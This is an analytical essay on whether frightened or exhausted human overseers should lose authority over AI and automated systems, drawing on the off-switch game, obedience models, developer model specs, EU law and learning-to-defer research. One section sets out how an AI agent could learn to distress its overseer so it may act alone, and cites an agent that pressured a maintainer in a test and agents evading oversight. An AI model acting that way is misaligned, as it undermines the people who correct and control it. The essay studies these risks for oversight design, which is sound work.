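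Even a perfect measure of the engineer's fear would not show whether she is compromised, because the electric-shock experiments suggest that people can be anxious without making worse decisions. Testing her performance is more direct. In the psychomotor vigilance test, a person presses a button whenever a signal appears on a screen, and slow or missed responses reveal a lack of sleep. A three-minute version would probably detect that she had slept only two hours, but it could miss the effect of dread, which may change what she wants without slowing her reactions.

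### What a fairly good test would do

Suppose an employer nevertheless finds a test that identifies 80% of compromised overseers (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of sound ones (its specificity). If 5% of overseers are compromised at any one time, testing 1,000 of them gives these results:

| | Compromised | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Kept | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 135 people removed, 95 (about 70%) were fit to decide, and ten compromised overseers remain in charge. In 2003, a committee of the US National Research Council used the same arithmetic to argue against polygraph screening at nuclear weapons laboratories. Under its assumptions, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 loyal ones.

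A policy can still improve decisions when most of its removals are mistakes. In the earlier example, a calm engineer is right 84% of the time, one whose fear has halved her *d′* is right 69% of the time, and the automated check is right 80% of the time. If each of the 1,000 overseers faces one decision and the check replaces everyone who fails the test, replacing the 40 compromised people who fail gains 4.4 correct decisions and replacing the 95 sound ones who fail loses 3.8, a net gain of 0.6 per 1,000 decisions. If a rested colleague takes over instead, the gain is six. The choice of replacement matters more here than a modest improvement in the test would.

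An employer that tests people only when it already has a reason for concern will make far fewer false accusations than one that monitors everybody all the time. For example, if 40% of engineers who have slept only two hours and caused the last outage are compromised, 84% of those in this group who fail the test are compromised.

### The European ban

In the European Union, an employer may not be allowed to use AI to test whether an overseer is emotionally compromised. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators cited the systems' limited reliability and the imbalance of power between employers and staff.

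Under the Act's definition, the ban covers only emotion recognition based on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's guidelines say that inferring emotion from written text alone falls outside it. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so a hospital may use a camera to detect an engineer's drooping eyelids, but it needs the exception to use one to detect dread.

The Commission interprets that exception strictly. In its view, "safety" means protecting life and health, not property, and general monitoring of stress at work is not a medical use. The hospital could argue that patients may come to harm if the bookings disappear. Grigorev could not have argued this about his course platform. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, so the exception's scope remains somewhat uncertain.

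### Fitness-for-duty rules

American nuclear power plants use rules that mostly remove the need to judge how anyone feels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally forbids people who operate or maintain safety-critical equipment to work more than 16 hours in any 24, or 72 hours in any seven days. In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that after 17 hours awake, people did a hand-eye coordination task about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Under a limit on hours, people who are still alert will sometimes be sent home, but nobody has to accuse them of being unfit, and everyone knows the limit in advance.

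When someone seems impaired but is within the limits, a trained supervisor or a member of the fitness-for-duty staff assesses them face to face. The person who raised the concern may not carry out the assessment. At the hospital, a rule like this would stop the manager who keeps phoning from reporting the engineer as unfit and then ruling on his own report.

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, is more intrusive. Commanders, medical staff and colleagues watch for anything that might affect a person's reliability, including family or money troubles, and an official can suspend someone from nuclear duties at once. Such a low threshold makes sense when a trained replacement is available, but less sense when the only other engineer who understands the system is on a plane.

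The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons, does not cover the president, who gives the launch order. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. An AI company would have the same gap if managers could suspend an engineer but nobody could suspend the executive who decides whether to release a model.

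Fitness checks also give people a reason to hide their problems. William Hoffman and his colleagues reported in 2022 that 56% of 3,765 pilots they surveyed had avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificates. An overseer who expects to lose her authority for admitting fear will learn to hide it. American airline rules partly address this by letting pilots declare themselves too fatigued to fly and then forbidding the airline to let them continue. This works only if pilots can report fatigue without damaging their careers, and only for states that people notice in themselves.

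Requiring a second person's consent avoids the need to declare anyone unfit. American missile officers must turn their keys together, so a frightened officer can't launch alone even if nobody has noticed his fear. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. An officer on board later recalled that the exhausted captain furiously ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, calmed him down. Historians still dispute parts of this account.

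Requiring a second person's consent guards against reckless approvals but makes fearful refusals more damaging. In the signal-detection example, the engineer whose *d′* had halved let through 31% of harmful deletions and blocked 31% of harmless ones. If a calm colleague whose mistakes are independent of hers must also approve, the two together let through only about 5% of harmful deletions but block about 42% of harmless ones. If the engineer refuses a harmless repair, the hospital instead needs a colleague who can approve it over her objection.

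### The off-switch game

At that hour, the engineer may be working with only the AI agent. From her messages and how slowly she replies, it could classify her as unfit to decide. Whether it should ever act on that conclusion is a question about *corrigibility*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it and does not resist its operators' attempts to shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist.

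Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Switching off has a value of 0, and the value of the action, *U*, may be positive or negative.

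Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If a person who is right in a share *r* of cases decides, good actions go ahead with probability *r* and bad ones with probability 1 − *r*, so deferring to her is worth

0.6*r* − 0.8(1 − *r*) = 1.4*r* − 0.8.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
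|---|---|
| Act without asking | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 0.6 |
| Defer to one who is right 80% of the time | 0.32 |
| Defer to one who is right half the time | −0.1 |

In this example, the robot should defer to the overseer as long as she is right more than about 57% of the time. Below that, it should switch itself off rather than act alone.

The conclusion depends on the robot's estimate of the action. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 0.7 and deferring to the overseer who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.68, so the robot would do best to bypass a fairly competent person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But when an engineer and an AI agent disagree, the agent's estimate is in doubt.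 The same calculation applies to an agent that is wrongly confident, and they warn that such an agent will be difficult to correct.

The value also depends on which way she errs. If she is so frightened that she refuses everything, the value is 0, the same as switching the robot off. If she approves everything to end the phone calls, it is −0.2, the same as having no overseer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)) and a higher *β* means more erratic choices. She therefore makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. With *β* = 1, she would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring to her would be worth about 0.34. With *β* = 10, her choices are nearly random, and deferring is worth slightly less than zero. Panic may instead produce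 the worst mistakes when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, and proves that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Someone would still have to estimate those statistics for an emotionally compromised engineer.

### Obedience under a wrong model

The robot in the off-switch game faces a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from someone who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can obey each order, or it can use all her orders so far to estimate her preferences and take the action that best fits the estimate.

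They proved that the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The person's mistakes vary from order to order while her preferences stay the same, so pooling many orders cancels some of them, as it did in Goldberg's models of psychologists. The robot can gain more in the long run when the person is more erratic, but it also learns more slowly, because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants.

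The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than if it had followed orders. Suppose the hospital's agent models the engineer's aims as running time, cost and lost data. She refuses a repair because she has promised the fraud investigators that nobody will touch that server until Monday. The agent's model can't account for her refusal, so it looks like panic. An agent can't easily distinguish an overseer who is upset from one who values something its designers left out.

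Milli and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. The robot obeys for an initial period, say ten orders, while checking whether it can find preferences that would make each order sensible on its own. A robot with a complete model nearly always can. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying.

Milli and colleagues also found that one common way of estimating preferences, maximum likelihood, leads to the same actions however erratic the robot assumes the person to be. A robot using this method would not need to judge its overseer's state of mind. But the proof assumes that the person is equally erratic throughout. If an engineer is steady on Tuesday afternoon and desperate on Sunday night, the robot has to judge her state of mind to decide how much weight to give Sunday's orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide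 for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

### A reason to upset the overseer

None of these models includes a robot that can change how rational its overseer is. Real agents can send alarming messages, ask for approval at four in the morning, or repeat a request until the overseer loses patience. If the engineer's distress were grounds for dismissing her, an agent could get her dismissed by causing that distress.

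An agent can learn to upset its overseer without any malice, and its incentive to do so depends on who gains authority when the overseer loses it. Suppose a developer rewards an agent with one point for each finished task, and a calm overseer approves 70% of its proposals. If the agent may proceed alone once she is too upset to decide, upsetting her raises its expected reward from 0.7 to 1, and training will favour messages that upset her. If her removal pauses the task instead, upsetting her lowers the reward to 0.

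Critch and Krueger note that detailed models of human thinking, which would help a system judge when to defer, could also help it manipulate people. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a target for attack and examine how someone could undermine each of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. For example, someone can control an overseer's actions by threatening them. The paper mostly considers attacks by criminals and foreign governments, but it also includes AI agents that try to evade oversight. The agent that pressured a maintainer in AISI's exercise had already tried something similar.

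An agent could also do damage by reporting accurately but selectively. If it flags signs of stress only when the engineer refuses a request, every report may be true, but the record will still make cautious overseers look unstable. An employer can guard against this by having a separate system record the engineer's condition at fixed times, whatever she decides.

### What developers ask of their models

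OpenAI has addressed the emotional overseer fairly directly. On 29 October 2026, it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

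Under that rule, the hospital's agent could tell the engineer that she has slept for two hours and offer to call a colleague. It could not go ahead with the repair without her because it had concluded that she would have approved it if rested. OpenAI's earlier document *our approach to the model spec* explains this restraint. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because by training them to choose which instructions to obey, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

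Under the new Model Spec, models should also support people who try to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should flag evidence that oversight has been compromised. An agent may therefore report a problem with its overseer but may not decide whether the overseer is unfit. Mowshowitz welcomes the section on correction but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case, since waiting until morning does almost no harm, but the hospital's bookings can't wait that long.

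Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may decline to take part in something it judges wrong, as a conscientious objector would, and say why. It should not deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee it, or resist when they stop or retrain it. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen the model, or that Anthropic itself is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not resist being shut down. Theft and misconduct are far more serious than an engineer's fear, but here, as in the off-switch example, an unreliable overseer is a reason to stop.

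Under these rules, the agent can decline to carry out the deletion if the engineer approves it in a panic, but it has to accept her decision if she panics and refuses the harmless repair. After such a refusal, the bookings stay down until another person intervenes. Both documents describe what the companies want, and a model might not behave that way.

### When deference is dangerous

Critch and Krueger see value in an AI system that defers even when it is confident the human is wrong. They compare it to a doctor who must ask a patient's permission before giving an anaesthetic, although she expects him to refuse and is sure he would be better off with it. But they warn that too much deference could be catastrophic. If an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid let a single person shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

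The off-switch game does not rule out this danger. It sets the value of switching off at 0. Relative to that, keeping the grid running is worth a great deal in almost every case, so the robot's best choice would be to ignore a doubtful order to stop. A system built on that reasoning would also ignore a justified order if it underestimated the danger, for example because it had not detected that a power line was starting fires.

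Critch and Krueger's discussion of shutdown suggests a way to reduce the conflict. They point out that a self-driving car or an aircraft can't just stop exerting control, so a safe shutdown usually means handing control to a person or another system. It can be defined as reaching a state from which a human controller can safely proceed. For the grid, that could mean holding the current settings while a second operator confirms the order. The hospital's agent could leave every server as it is, save the log and call the next engineer on the list. But designers have to allow time for the person taking over to understand the situation, especially if the agent has just woken them.

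## What human oversight provides besides accuracy

Pausing, handing over control and calling a colleague can all improve a decision, but people also rely on overseers to decide which mistakes are worse, answer for what happens, listen to those affected, and change a system that pursues the wrong aim. According to the fourth step of the removal argument, oversight exists only to secure accurate decisions. If that were true, and the hospital's check were already right more often than any engineer, rested or not, the hospital would lose nothing by taking away the engineer's authority. But someone still has to do these other jobs even if the engineer predicts badly, though perhaps it should be someone else, and at a time other than 2:45 a.m.

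### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, one reason for the delay was that standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need.

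Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, developers will have to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that an overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. Overseers do not have to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive that requirement for policing and border control.

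For an AI agent, these are mostly powers to refuse. The hospital's agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. If it were, a check could block a deletion the engineer wanted without weakening her powers to refuse and to stop the agent, but a rule that pushed through a repair she had refused would weaken them.

The only psychological hazard mentioned in the Article is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Developers must help overseers stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus on developers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. The Article has no provision for the opposite problem, an overseer too frightened to accept a correct answer.

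Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the first two, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A bank relying on either of these exceptions can let a program refuse a loan as long as a human will reconsider the refusal on request.

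Adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the Article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

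The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for every use of force, as Santoro points out in his Modern War Institute essay. The 2023 version also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan was still calling for an update because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

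An organisation could therefore comply with any of these laws, in most cases, without a person approving each decision.

### Duties that people cannot perform

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people can't oversee algorithms in the way any of these documents require. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

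Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms are worse than useless, because the promise of a human reviewer leads people to accept faulty systems. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because judges could depart from its scores. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in using one that isn't allowed to.

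Later evidence mostly supports Green about people's abilities. Most of the bail judges did worse than their score, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But the Dane County judge did better than the score, and Green cites the Allegheny County workers as an exception.

Green supports his claim that human oversight legitimises bad systems with examples, but nobody has counted how many such systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer. He adds that even perfect oversight would legitimise unjust systems. Any safeguard that works could do the same, so the objection holds only when a system is wrong for reasons other than its errors, as critics believe police facial recognition is.

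The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of Green's scepticism. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions, each with a case against it:

| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
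| It will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Advisers on Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm could not change it |
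| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time and training, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on busy doctors to catch unsafe recommendations |
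| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges lacked training in using a score for partner violence |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was distracted when it killed a pedestrian |
| Overseers want to reduce the risks | Australian officials had targets that rewarded issuing many debt notices |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Emotion bears most clearly on the assumption that overseers are able to do the task. The EDPS warns that overseers may not be in the right psychological state to take control, especially when something unexpected happens.

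### Deciding which errors are worse

Data can't show how many needless delays are as bad as one lost database, so someone has to decide. Santoro argues that commanders should decide in advance, because soldiers under pressure can't consistently weigh missed threats against civilian deaths.

Studies of people making decisions support him. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

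But the harm an error does can change suddenly. In the earlier example, a lost database was 20 times as bad as a needless delay, and the best threshold was about −0.4. A check with that threshold and the calm engineer's *d′* of 2 would block 92% of harmful deletions and 27% of harmless ones. Then a motorway crash fills the emergency department, and a delay becomes ten times as harmful as before. A lost database is now only twice as bad as a delay, so the best threshold rises to about 0.75, which blocks 60% of harmful deletions and 4% of harmless ones.

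Someone has to adjust the check to account for the crash, but it doesn't have to be the engineer. The senior doctor on duty knows more about the emergency department than the engineer does, and could switch the check to a threshold that the hospital had chosen for such nights. A person has to weigh the errors at the time only if the stakes have changed in a way that nobody planned for.

### Answering for the result

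When a system causes harm, people want someone to explain what happened, put it right and, if there was wrongdoing, face a penalty. A human signature can seem to guarantee this even when the person who signed had little control.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator who takes the blame can similarly protect the system's reputation and its makers. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the surprised pilots in control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes her observation that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

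Green describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The investigation had been careless, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

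Some operators who take the blame do share the fault. The driver of the Uber test car was watching a television show on her phone when the car hit the pedestrian in 2018, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators found that the company had not done enough to prevent such distraction.

People who want to keep a human in the loop often worry that nobody will be responsible without one. Santoro replies that responsibility extends to everyone who designed, bought, tested or deployed the system. An engineer who followed the protocols in good faith bears a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored known faults, and the same distinction applies to careful and negligent buyers. Military law already separates mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, though Santoro accepts that those categories would need to be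 extended to the new roles.

Spreading responsibility across many people can also mean that nobody is held responsible. If a school is bombed because ten people each made a small, forgivable mistake, there may be nobody to punish. An organisation can reduce this risk by naming a senior person in advance who will answer for the rule. Lawmakers can also let victims claim compensation without proving fault, as a 2024 EU directive does for defective software. Neither measure requires a person to be involved when the decision is made.

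If the head of operations had to answer for the check's decisions, the engineer would have less to dread and so might even become a better overseer.

### Hearing the person affected

People have a right to a hearing before the state decides whether they go to jail or owe it money, though not before a hospital deletes a duplicate server. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported. It often spread annual earnings evenly across the year, so a person who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six could appear to have hidden income. An official who listened to that person could have spotted the mistake.

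Listening would have made those decisions more accurate, but it also has value when the debt is real. Anyone the state accuses deserves a chance to answer and an explanation they can understand.

A hearing can come after the decision if someone can still reverse it, as with a refused loan. Green objects that many people don't know how to request a review or can't afford one, and that the harm has already happened by the time a review happens. This is a strong argument for holding the hearing before the state detains someone or takes away a child, because a later review can't undo time spent in jail.

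An official who hears a person's case doesn't need to be good at predicting. If a prisoner says he has a job waiting, the official can check the claim and enter the result into a statistical rule. But some people argue that applying the usual rule to them would be unjust, and that argument can't be entered as a fact. Green thinks individual justice requires human judgment in such cases. The official should be calm enough to listen and needs the authority to change the result, because otherwise the hearing is only a formality.

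### Keeping the power to change the system's goals

A rule can predict the wrong thing very accurately. If the hospital's check counts only lost data as harm, it will approve deleting a server that runs the intensive care alarms but stores no data. People must be able to notice such gaps and rewrite the rule, which they can do between decisions.

Stopping a system can be urgent, so someone with the power to do it should be available whenever the system runs. That person doesn't need to be very accurate if stopping does little harm. If losing a database is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing it is above about 5%. A nervous engineer whose alarms are false nine times out of ten would therefore still do more good than harm with a stop button. She would do much more harm if she could shut down a power grid, because each false alarm could cause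 a blackout.

The people who set a system's goals also need some contact with individual cases, or they may never learn that the rule leaves something out. Reviewing a sample of past decisions would give them that contact without putting them under pressure.

Green wants institutions to take over much of this work. Under his proposal for *institutional oversight*, a government agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could work mostly alone on decisions that need little discretion. An untrustworthy one could not be used for decisions that need a lot. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the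 algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

The agency would also have to test people using the algorithm, first members of the public and then the officials who would use it, to show that its overseers could do their job. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

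*The Human Oversight Fallacy* likewise calls for a move from reactive approval to control built into the system's structure, while keeping human oversight as a necessary safeguard. Green's proposal would give people the time, which the engineer lacks, to think about what a system is for. But an elected council can approve a bad system, and it can't meet quickly enough to stop one that is failing, so someone must still be able to shut it down. The proposal also covers only governments, so a private hospital would need another outside body to review its plans.

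### What an inaccurate overseer can still provide

If the engineer's approvals are less reliable than the check, she can still stop the agent, report that the stakes have changed, and help rewrite the rule later. She doesn't need the power to approve actions the check has blocked to do any of this. The case for involving a human at the moment of decision is stronger when the decision is about a person and is irreversible. But that person needs someone who can listen, and a panicked official may not be able to.

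Some people think a human must always make the decision to kill, however accurate machines become. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. If he is right, a lower error rate can't justify removing the soldier from the decision. But a soldier's decision to fire shows respect for the person he may kill only if he actually considers that person. A terrified soldier who fires at a white van within two seconds may not have considered the driver at all.

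## Dividing authority before the difficult moment

A hospital has to divide authority between its engineers and its automated statistical rule before it knows what problems will arise. A sensible starting point is to give the rule authority if it would do less damage on average than the engineers, across both ordinary cases and cases unlike the data it was built on.

### The break-even share

Imagine that the rule errs in 10% of ordinary cases and the human in 20%. On shifted cases, the rule errs in 60% and the human in 30%. If *s* is the share of shifted cases and every error is equally bad, the expected losses are

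rule: 0.10(1 − *s*) + 0.60*s*

human: 0.20(1 − *s*) + 0.30*s*.

The two are equal when *s* is 25%, and below that the rule does better. For other numbers, let *a* be the rule's advantage on ordinary cases, *b* the human's advantage on shifted ones, and *k* the number of times worse an error is when the case is shifted. The rule then has the lower expected loss when

*s* < *a* / (*a* + *kb*).

| Human's state | Cost of an error on a shifted case | *a* | *b* | Rule does better below |
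|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Same as on an ordinary case | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Calm | Ten times as high | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Emotionally compromised | Ten times as high | 0.20 | 0.15 | 12% |

In the last row, emotion has raised the human's error rate to 30% on ordinary cases and 45% on shifted ones. This strengthens the argument for using the rule, as we would expect from the removal argument. But high stakes weaken it here, because the most harmful errors occur on shifted cases, which the rule handles worst. If panic pushed her error rate on shifted cases above 60%, the rule would do better whatever the share of shifted cases.

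These numbers are only illustrative, and the share of shifted cases is usually unknown. A hospital that has found no shifted cases in its last 100 deletions can be fairly confident that the share has been below about 3%, which is just enough to decide the second row. But it may have failed to recognise some. Unusual faults also often cause emergencies, so the share at 2:45 on a Sunday morning could be several times the annual figure.

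Giving every case to the rule, or every case to the human, also causes avoidable errors. When a quarter of cases are shifted, the rule and the calm human each err in 22.5% of all cases. If the hospital could tell shifted cases from ordinary ones, it could cut the error rate to 15% by giving the ordinary cases to the rule and the shifted ones to the human.

### Sorting cases one at a time

A statistical rule can leave a case to a person when its confidence score is low. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe a rule that answers only if this score reaches a threshold. A rule that is right 80% of the time could in principle answer 80% of cases without a mistake if every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, but real rules fall short of this. Rescaling overconfident scores rarely helps much, because the cases usually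 stay in the same order.

Distribution shift can make a rule wrong without lowering its confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, the models' mean accuracy fell to 15%, yet they abstained on almost no pictures. Missing information can have a similar effect. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it received a third as many video frames.

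Some methods guarantee a maximum error rate among the cases a rule answers, but usually only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026) states this assumption and makes no claim about shifted data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes an alternative, Rejectron, which takes old cases with known answers and a batch of new cases without them. It looks for classifiers that agree on the old cases but disagree on the new ones, and abstains where they disagree. A hospital could use Rejectron after taking over a clinic full of old servers. It would not help with a single strange deletion, or if the servers looked the same as before but idle ones now held the emergency copy of the bookings.

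*Learning to defer* also accounts for the human's ability. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) train a rule together with a second component, the *rejector*, which chooses whether the rule or the human decides each case. Ideally, the rejector sends a case to the human when she is at least as likely as the rule to be right. If the rule has a 70% chance of being right about a deletion and the engineer has an 80% chance, the case goes to her. Because the two components learn together, the rule can specialise in cases that she finds hard. Designers can also cap the share of cases she receives.

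The rejector uses only the same inputs as the rule, while the human may know more. The rejector could learn that the engineer is good at judging old servers, but not that she has just found a renamed server in the change log.

Most versions also assume that the human is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. The paper's system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and sends her fewer cases when it drops. On a picture-sorting task with simulated experts, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Replaying real people's answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could not be distinguished from zero.

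Most of that gain came from learning when the expert usually gets worse, rather than from detecting that she had gotten worse. When the system received no feedback on her answers, it lost at most 0.36 points. An engineer who makes two overrides a month provides too little data to show a regular pattern or to judge her recent performance, and her dread may start suddenly, after a single phone call.

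Mou and colleagues also assume that the task does not change. If the engineer starts making more mistakes because the cases have become harder, the system may treat this as a decline in her ability and give more cases to the rule, which may be doing even worse. And if the system rarely defers to her, it can't detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest passing her an occasional case to check.

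*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats human attention as something each case uses up. In the paper's simulations, people improve as they warm up and then tire, so sending them an easy case early can reduce their accuracy on a hard one later. The system must keep their workload between an upper and a lower limit. A lower limit could also keep them in practice, which the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) presents as necessary for overseeing AI.

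### Testing for private information

An employer can also test whether its experts use relevant facts that the rule lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. A standard score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to estimate who needs to stay in hospital. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

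The doctors made the right decision for only 55% of patients, while the score at its best threshold was right for 79%. That comparison overstates the score's advantage, because the threshold would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them. At a threshold that missed as few of these patients as the doctors did, the score was right for 53% of patients.

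To test whether the doctors used information beyond the nine facts, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had added only noise, swapping should have helped about as often as it hurt. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in two. Being in hospital may make an urgent procedure more likely, which could explain part of the result, although a different specialist usually decided on the procedure.

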